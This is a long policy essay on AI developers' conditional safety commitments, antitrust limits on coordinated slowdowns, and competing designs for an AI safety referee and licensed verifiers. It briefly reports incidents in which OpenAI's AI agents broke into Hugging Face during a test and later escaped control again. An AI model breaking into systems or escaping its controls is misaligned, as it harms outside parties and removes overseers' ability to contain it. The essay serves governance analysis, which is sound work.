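### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies say they may loosen their requirements in response to competitors. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that once someone else has created a danger, one more company adds little to it.

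A clause like this could keep rivals honest. Take the example in which two firms compete for a prize worth 100. Each gets 50 if both are careful and 30 if both cut corners, while a firm that cuts corners alone gets 64. If firm A will match any shortcut by firm B, then B gets 64 only until A reacts. Suppose B cuts corners from the start, and its payoff is an average of 64 and 30, weighted by the share of the race before and after A's reaction. If A reacts after a share t of the race, B gets

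64t + 30(1 − t) = 30 + 34t.

This is less than 50 when t is below about 0.59, so B is better off being careful as long as A reacts before 59% of the race is over.

The threat works only if A can see what B is doing. If A is slow to respond, B comes out ahead anyway. If A mistakenly matches a shortcut that B never took, B may respond in kind, and both firms end up with 30. OpenAI's clause refers to releases, which anyone can see, so it wouldn't be triggered by a rival that was careless with its most powerful model inside the company.

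The clause also gives the least careful firm a lot of influence. One trailing company with poor safeguards could release a dangerous model and give every competitor a reason to relax its own safeguards. The trailing firm's model may do much less damage than whatever the leaders then feel free to do. Each company also decides for itself whether the condition has been met, when it would benefit from deciding that it has.

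Anthropic went further in February 2026, when Time reported that it had dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could ensure in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It now promised to consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. This makes some sense, because a leader can wait more easily than a company that is behind. But if two companies made this promise and each believed it was slightly behind, neither would be committed to considering a delay.

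### "Pacing the Frontier"

In *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, employees of the same companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many signatories did not want a pause but wanted the option.

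John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It matters when, as Fudenberg and Koh describe, two firms would both rather slow down but neither trusts the other to do so. After July 2026, no head of a leading lab could plausibly think that the rivals' scientists were all content with the pace.

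A company can know what a rival would like to do without knowing what the rival will do. Signing was easy, and the signatories can't commit their employers. The companies also kept releasing models. Gray Swan added reports on four new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind between 12 and 18 November alone. Research inside the companies may still have slowed, but outsiders can't tell from the releases.

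### Why no company can check a rival's slowdown

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not how much computing power it spends on research, how far along its next model is, or how many of its AI agents are working on the one after that. A company that had slowed down would therefore look much like one that was saving its best model for internal use. A company whose training run had failed could also claim that it had slowed down on purpose.

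OpenAI's accident shows how hard the checking would be. OpenAI took days to connect its own agents with a break-in that the victim had already noticed. A competitor without access to OpenAI's systems would have been even less likely to make the connection.

Rivals can't simply inspect each other, because the inspectors would learn the trade secrets that decide the race. Amodei wants evaluators embedded in AI companies, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors in banks. He calls this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators whatever its rivals did, and by November it had begun working with them.

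That is a useful start and gives other firms some reason to believe Anthropic, but it does not reassure Anthropic about them. In Gan's model, one lab that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

### The antitrust problem

Even if AI companies found a way to check on one another, an agreement to slow down might break US law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who lose money because of such an agreement can sue for three times their loss. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as automatically illegal. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not violate Section 1.

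Good intentions are a weaker defence in antitrust cases than one might expect. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case about an engineers' society that barred its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and said such an argument should be made to Congress. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying competition makes AI unsafe would be making much the same argument.

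Courts have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on common safeguards. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using their joint work on pollution control to delay cleaner equipment, so that none of them would have to compete by installing it. The companies settled without admitting guilt. Developers that agreed on common AI safeguards could also quietly agree not to offer better ones.

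The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. This is a rough ordering, and details could move a particular agreement up or down.

| Agreement between competing developers | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks, stolen weights or dangerous model behaviour | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Design shared safety tests that anyone may use | Low to moderate, and higher if the tests shut out smaller rivals |
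| Refuse to release any model that fails a shared test | Substantial, because competitors jointly decide what customers can buy |
| Limit how fast they improve their models | High, because customers pay for better models |

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs, or at least made them possible by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman answered that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed soon afterwards that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

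On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They object to the companies making a private deal. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

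The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' public replies as acceptance, and cites "Pacing the Frontier" as an earlier step. It even uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. It contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and Stan points out that it does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The case has obvious weaknesses. Several executives have said publicly that slowing down would be wise, but that doesn't necessarily mean they agreed to do it. Subscribers would also have to show that they received worse products as a result, which the steady release of new models that autumn makes harder. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it suggests that the companies were working together, though joint work on safety may have nothing to do with the pace of development. Whatever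 happens in court, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of safety talks with other companies. A company that openly asks whether such talks are legal may see its question quoted in a complaint.

### Whether an exemption is needed

Many critics think the companies are asking for too much. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law, Huamani reports. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or keeping rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call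 the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The critics have a point about motive, because a joint slowdown would preserve the leader's position and save every participant a lot of money on computing, whether or not it made anyone safer. But a self-interested request can still be reasonable, and the critics' suspicion applies much more to a broad exemption than to Amodei's narrow one.

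Others argue that the companies don't need an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The reasoning is that existing antitrust principles are enough to identify genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation, a claim that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors for debate. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a proposed plan. A favourable answer lowers the legal risk, but customers can still sue.

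Congress has considered something in between. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 that would protect AI labs that share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

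Considering each kind of cooperation separately resolves much of the disagreement. Miller is probably right about sharing warnings and designing tests, for which guidance may be enough. But an agreement on speed would restrict what the companies compete on, and a letter from a regulator would not protect it from private lawsuits.

### What an outside body could add

The simplest way around the antitrust problem is for government to set the limit. If a law caps how fast companies may hand research over to AI, they can comply without agreeing to anything with rivals. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit accept this route. A law also binds companies that would never have joined a voluntary deal, and it removes the excuse that someone else relaxed first. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*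 that labs' decisions have to serve the public interest, which competitors negotiating among themselves have little reason to put first.

Verification needs a body that all the companies will let in and none of them controls. It could compare computing records, test logs and release decisions across companies to check, for example, whether a firm had cut its testing from six months to three. But if it told each company about the others' plans, it could become the channel for an illegal agreement, even if the companies never met. It could avoid most of that danger by reporting only whether each firm had kept to the rule.

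Companies would still need to talk to one another for some useful work, especially after an accident. Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents escaped again in September 2026 and that the company paused training for a second time. Rivals that use similar training methods needed to know quickly what had gone wrong. An official could chair meetings between the companies, keep minutes and end any discussion of prices or launch dates. Congress could then give legal protection to conversations held under those conditions, but not to private deals.

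The 2026 proposals differ widely on which body should have these powers. Any such body would need authority over leading firms as well as trailing firms, because both have cut safety corners without a referee.

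## Choosing who should be the referee

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies each proposed a referee that drew on an existing institution. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government agency. Hassabis prefers an industry body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman wants an international forum that borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

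An invented case makes the plans easier to compare. An American company six months behind the leader has nearly finished a new model. In its own quick tests, the company found signs that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and a proper check would take another month. The company would rather release the model now and have no referee.

### What the company has to do today

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires the company to show its model to anyone before release. President Trump's June executive order only encourages developers of advanced AI to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in earlier drafts.

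The company could also sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Trump signed it on 29 September with senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Some were already doing parts of this.

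The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company then agreed to do.

| Step | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
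| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check that it is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That is relevant to OpenAI's accident in July, but not obviously relevant to a question about biological weapons.

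If the trailing company signed, it would set its own standard, hire its own auditor and report to its own board. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The company could therefore release its model on 2 January, with the audit barely begun, without having missed a deadline. Nobody outside the company would have made a decision, so it would have nothing to appeal.

A trailing firm could also decline to take part. The heads of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the Accord, but neither company signed. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that the text sets no penalties and that its chief architect was Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is not among the three front-runners. So some firms outside the lead will join a scheme if it requires little of them. Their joining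 still has some value, because SpaceX's AI arm, which failed the July safety index, has now accepted an outside auditor. The Accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but a board can't make anyone take part without a law behind it.

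Washington does have a much stronger tool in export controls, although Congress didn't design them for this purpose. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating with no established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners at first.

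Officials could probably stop the trailing company's model in the same way if they heard about it in time. But the company would not know what standard its model had to meet, how long the decision would take, or how to challenge it. A proper referee would have to provide all three.

### A government agency like the FAA

The FAA checks a new type of airliner before it carries any passengers. The manufacturer agrees with the agency on which safety rules apply, tests the design on the ground and in the air, and hands over the results. FAA engineers review the results, helped by manufacturer employees whom the FAA has authorised to act on its behalf. The process usually takes five to nine years. The FAA can ground the aircraft later, and a manufacturer that loses its certificate can appeal to a separate safety board and then to a federal court.

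Amodei wants government to be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model in a similar way. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislators with several options for doing this. Under the one it describes in most detail, the trailing company's model would go through these steps:

1. The company tests the model. On release it publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and how the company tested them. Every six months it also publishes a report on the risks of its models.
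2. An independent evaluator gets access to the company's most capable models and to the full versions of its reports, and publishes a review.
3. A government agency reads these documents and looks for specific violations. The company may have left out a required document, chosen an evaluator who was unqualified or had a stake in the company, or given the evaluator too little time or access. Or someone may have found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.
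4. If the agency finds a violation, it can seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the company corrects the problem. In extreme cases it can seek limits on models already in use.
5. The company can challenge the decision in court. In one version the agency can't impose anything itself and has to sue, with a faster route for imminent dangers.

This is weaker than what the FAA does, because none of these steps makes the company wait. The system card comes out with the model, and the evaluator reviews a report that appears every six months, so the trailing company could release its model and deal with the agency afterwards. That might be good enough for a model that runs on the company's own computers, since the company can switch it off, but it would be too late if people had already downloaded the weights. A legislator who wants the power Amodei describes in his essay would have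 to add a rule that keeps the riskiest models off the market until an evaluator has reported on them.

The rule would have to work much faster than aircraft certification, since a referee that took five years to review each model would in effect ban them all.

A referee will find it harder to know whether a model is safe than to act quickly. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break and then bend a real wing until it does, but nobody can do the equivalent for an AI model. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, says there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models outgrow the tests, the results are more uncertain than they look, and a certificate means little if the system changes the following month. The paper suggests certifying a company's procedures and its continuous monitoring instead of a single set of test scores.

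An airliner also can't hurt anyone while it is still a design on the manufacturer's computers, but an AI model can do harm before it is released, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. A referee that checked models only at release would have missed that accident.

A government agency is not automatically independent of the industry either. The FAA relied on Boeing's own staff to do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, and after China and the European Union had done so.

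### An industry body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Lawyers call this kind of body a self-regulatory organisation, but membership is compulsory. As Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, every brokerage must belong to FINRA to trade securities. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can reject its rules. FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or shut it down permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

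Hassabis would start with a much looser, voluntary system in which companies with frontier models share each one with a new Standards Body up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities, with help from federal agencies and the national laboratories. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

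He doesn't say what would happen if a model did badly during the voluntary stage. The trailing company in the example could avoid finding out by not submitting its model. If its rivals submitted theirs, it would also gain time on them.

If the review delays the leader's release by a month, the trailing company is five months behind instead of six. By the formula from the months-behind example, its chance of winning rises by a third, from 11.9% to 15.9%, without it skipping any of its own tests. Hassabis expects the title of "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which might persuade some companies to join. To make up for the delay, the prestige would have to be worth more than 4% of the whole prize to the leader.

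Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for a clear roadmap from the voluntary stage to a mandatory one. Hassabis says the tests must first be "effective and robust" but gives no date. Companies that had joined would want the mandatory stage to come quickly, since every rival that stayed out would be gaining on them. Those rivals would have a strong incentive to argue that the tests weren't ready. A law could prevent this dispute by setting a date in advance.

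Thomas's design has no voluntary stage. Any developer with a large enough model would have to follow the body's rules, and even models it used only internally would have to pass safety tests. Examiners would audit the developer's work, from choosing training data to monitoring the model after release.

His April article gives an example that happens to fit the trailing company. If a model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk, the developer must run further tests. If these go badly, it must add safeguards or keep the model off the market. A developer that releases the model anyway faces suspension and fines. Under this rule, the company would have to do the month of checking it wanted to avoid.

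The company could dispute the result, first by trying to settle with the industry body's enforcement staff. If that failed, there would be a formal decision, which the company could appeal to the body's board, then to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The supervisor could also itself take action against the company if the body did nothing.

The choice of supervisor is less clear. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body like FINRA that would report to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. Thomas accepts that the SEC has unmatched experience overseeing such bodies, but it has neither the technical expertise nor the security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor from CAISI, the government office that already tests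 frontier models.

Kahn writes that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to oversee self-regulatory organisations. That seems too strong, since Congress has set up similar arrangements under other agencies for the electricity grid and horse racing. Either way, Congress would have to pass a new law to require AI developers to join such an organisation.

### Why policing AI companies differs from policing brokers

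FINRA has more than 3,000 members, and an AI version might have a dozen. Thomas thinks a small group would be easier to watch, but each member would have far more influence. He also expects companies to want their rivals inspected, because any given rule burdens some firms more than others. This is an advantage in a race, because the leader would welcome a referee slowing down a trailing firm that cut corners.

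But competitors can also share an interest in weak enforcement. In 1994 two economists found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing that market. The SEC responded by requiring more public seats on the predecessor's board, and FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

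FINRA still has a reputation for leniency. It can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", and Kahn describes a study by SLCG Economic Consulting that found at least 13 firms deserved the label, but FINRA gave it to none in the first year. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to follow the rules properly. A fine of that size would hardly deter an AI company that hopes to be worth trillions, so the power to suspend its model matters much more.

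AI testing also produces dangerous secrets. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an AI referee's tests would soon turn up findings that are themselves national security assets, which no FINRA examination has ever done. Early access to every leading company's models would also make the referee one of the most valuable targets in the world for spies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding from the start which findings are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified. They warn that officials will otherwise tend to classify more and more.

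### An international forum like the IAEA

Governments set up the IAEA in 1957. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Each country declares what material it has and where, and inspectors visit to measure it and install seals and cameras. If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

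Countries accept this partly because of a bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and to let inspectors in, and in return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

Altman proposes a similar bargain in the *Financial Times* article that SiliconANGLE describes. A US-led forum would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules." *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) had said in June that an international organisation should also make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary.

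Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that OpenAI developed the idea further in September, just before Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for compatible national and international standards, common ways of measuring what models can do, and shared rules for reporting accidents. The company promised to start working on industry standards immediately, "with or without government support."

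Altman has not said who would test the trailing company's model under this plan. OpenAI's proposal for American law would have CAISI do the testing. But according to longform.social, OpenAI doesn't want CAISI to become a gatekeeper, and thinks developers should remain responsible for deciding when to release a model. In that case, the company would hear CAISI's opinion about biological weapons and then make its own decision, with no formal block to appeal.

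The forum's main penalty would presumably be to withhold the technology it shares. That might matter a great deal to a country with no AI industry, but a company only six months behind the leader builds its own models and would lose little. The threat would be more serious if members also agreed to deny chips and computing power to anyone who broke the rules, but the plan as SiliconANGLE reports it doesn't include this.

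Checking compliance would also be harder. Nuclear inspectors look for a scarce physical material, and treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but nobody can tell from the outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the source of most of the IAEA's work, also treats leaders and latecomers differently. It lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and does not require them to open all their facilities to inspection. An AI forum that copied this would watch the trailing firms and trust the leaders, which would be a mistake because many of the known lapses came from leading companies.

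A country can also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA isn't known for responding rapidly to change, but Altman said in February 2026 that an AI version of it would need to, according to Outlook India.

### Speed, expertise and political pressure

The table shows what would happen to the trailing company's model under the Accord and each of the three designs. For the industry body, it uses Thomas's version, which is the most complete.

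| | White House Accord | Agency (Anthropic) | Industry body (Thomas) | International forum (Altman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have to wait? | No | No | Yes, until it passes | Not stated |
| Who tests it? | The company, with an auditor it hires | The company and an independent evaluator | The industry body | CAISI, under OpenAI's plan for the US |
| Who decides on release? | The company | The company, unless the agency or a court steps in | The industry body | The company |
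| What if it fails? | No penalty | Fines, a ban on further releases or limits on use | More tests, fines or suspension | Possible loss of shared technology |
| Who hears an appeal? | Nobody | A court | The board, the supervisor, then a court | Not stated |

An industry body should be the quickest to update its tests. FINRA can make a minor rule change immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. Larger changes often take a few months. Federal agencies often need years to write a rule, and treaties can take longer.

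It could also hire better people. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and he doubts that Congress would ever pay civil servants that much. But government has other advantages, which OpenAI lists as classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in defending against biological and other weapons. Someone deciding whether a model could help make a biological weapon would want both the engineers and the classified knowledge. Hassabis's plan allows for this, since his Standards Body would test models together with federal agencies.

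Political interference is a serious danger in a race, because delaying one company helps the others. If an official who disliked the leading company delayed its model by a month, the trailing company would gain as much as if it had avoided a month of review itself. CAISI has already had political trouble. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned in July 2026 after about three months.

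Thomas argues that an independent agency no longer offers much protection, since the president can now dismiss the heads of such agencies at will. Under his plan, only the industry body's board could remove its own members, and their terms would last more than four years. That would help, but a hostile president could still pressure the body through its supervisor, which would approve its budget and could veto new board members or issue its own rules. The right to challenge a decision in court is probably the better protection, whichever design Congress chooses. Anthropic's framework also includes this right, along with a duty to treat equally capable models alike.

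In practice, an agency and an industry body could be quite similar. Both need a law behind them, both can use outside testers, and a court can settle disputes under either. The main difference is whether companies help write the rules. Letting them help makes sense for technical tests that need constant updating, as long as independent members have a majority on the board and the government can act when the industry body will not.

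Hassabis would let his Standards Body coordinate an industry-wide slowdown "if deemed necessary", but he doesn't say who would decide that it was. Government should make that decision, because a slowdown could suit the companies on the board for commercial reasons and would raise the antitrust problem again. An industry body could still advise on when a slowdown was necessary and check that every company was complying.

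### Foreign companies and models anyone can download

Kahn reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, much sooner than many people had expected. A referee that covered only American companies would have had no authority over it. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models that no government controls could have the hacking abilities of today's best models, and perhaps far worse ones.

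Hassabis would apply his tests to every frontier model that reaches the American market, wherever it comes from. Thomas suggests that foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would get no vote on them, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company help test an American model's hacking skills. Cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign model until the American version had passed.

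Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, need a different approach because their makers may have no business in the United States to lose. Thomas would put the duty on whoever deploys the model in the United States. The supervisor would, at public expense, keep a list of models that had passed its tests. A business could use only models on the list, and would have to declare that it had not weakened their safeguards.

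Thomas admits that a determined individual could still download a forbidden model, but he thinks the rules would cover most business use, where most of the activity and much of the risk lies. That is reasonable for everyday accidents but less reassuring for biological weapons, where one malicious person may be enough. Kahn points out that rules about the American market also wouldn't affect a model that a foreign government built for its own army.

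An international agreement would have to deal with those cases, and the politics are discouraging. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw no reason to do more while America was ahead. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that even allies such as the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would want an American body paid for by industry to set the world's standards, and they would reserve seats for allies from the beginning. Google has proposed a more modest arrangement in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. That might spread more easily than a single world body, although each country would have to trust the others' tests.

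### Whether a reluctant company can stay out

A trailing company can avoid the referee under the Accord and during the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. It can probably also avoid the referee under Altman's forum, unless American law adopts the forum's standards. It can't avoid an agency or an industry body backed by law, provided the law's thresholds are low enough to cover the company.

A foreign company's willingness to accept review depends on how much it wants American customers. In the months-behind example, refusing the 30-day review raised the trailing company's chance of winning by a third. If refusing also cost it the American market, and that market made up more than a quarter of the prize, it would do better to accept. A company only two months behind would accept if the market made up more than about 19%. Many European and Asian developers would probably accept the review under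 those conditions. A Chinese company that sells mainly at home would not, and neither would one that gives its models away.

The voluntary stage may still be useful for trying out the tests, since a compulsory test that doesn't work would delay every company for nothing. But the firms most willing to volunteer probably have the least to hide, so their good results would be weak evidence about the company in the example, which had a reason to avoid the test. Congress could also make some duties compulsory before the referee has all its powers. It could first require every frontier developer to give notice of a new model and let a government tester examine it, then add the power to block a release once the tests are good enough to justify it.

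## Deciding who picks and pays the safety inspectors

A government that can't hire enough AI engineers could let private companies inspect AI developers, and inspect only those companies itself. Legislators call such a company an independent verification organisation, or verifier for short. Several verifiers would compete for the same clients, whereas a FINRA-style body covers a whole industry by itself. Verifiers would also need a government licence, unlike the auditors in the White House Accord.

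### How licensed verification works

The basic scheme has four steps:

1. Government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe.
2. Companies that want to be verifiers propose ways of checking for that outcome, and government licenses those that seem competent and independent.
3. A developer hires a verifier, opens its models and records to it, and earns a certificate if it passes.
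4. Government audits the verifiers and can take away their licences.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed this in 2019 as "regulatory markets". Their version requires developers to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version that rewards developers with protection from lawsuits. A non-profit called Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

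Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and that competition would push them to keep their methods current. But competition would also push verifiers to please their customers, and a developer in a race may want a quick inspection and a clean report.

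### What a certificate earns

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, is the most demanding of the current measures. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. It has not become law, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still in committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

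The bill would make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier. It covers those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The verifier judges whether the developer's precautions are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The verifier must also consider models the developer uses only internally. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer has less chance to tone the report down first.

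Under this bill, a developer that hires a verifier and cooperates would avoid fines of up to $1 million a day, but would get no certificate and no protection from lawsuits. A bad report would not automatically stop a release, though later regulations could make some fixes compulsory. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to the report, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

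A smaller developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety policy. A well-funded start-up trailing the leaders could therefore pass by following a weak policy, as long as the policy met the government's minimum requirements. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even though Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less computing power to train in future.

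California has already enacted a much milder law, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will choose verifiers, and no developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court can consider the audit and still find against the developer.

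The first draft offered a far stronger reward for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains that certification would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. In its analysis, the committee warned that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves victims to bear the loss. A later version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state commission to write safety standards. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August. The software trade group BSA welcomed the change but still called the bill premature. The final law includes neither the complete defence nor the state standards.

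Connecticut's governor signed a law on 27 May 2026 (LegiScan, *CT SB00005*, 2026) that sets up a pilot with at most five verifiers from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), each verifier proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the state decides whether to approve the plan.

A Connecticut developer can use its certificate as evidence only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only if the certificate covers that kind of harm. A cybersecurity certificate, for example, would not help a company whose model gave someone dangerous medical advice. Developers cannot use the certificate against the state's attorney general, or if they acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a fix the verifier required.

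| | FRONTIER Act | California SB 813 | Connecticut pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Bill, not enacted | Signed 9 September 2026 | Signed 27 May 2026, starts July 2027 |
| Must developers hire a verifier? | Yes, the largest ones | No | No |
| What does verification earn? | Compliance with the law, but no protection from lawsuits | Evidence that a court may weigh | Evidence in private injury and property cases only |
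| Can the verifier lose its status? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

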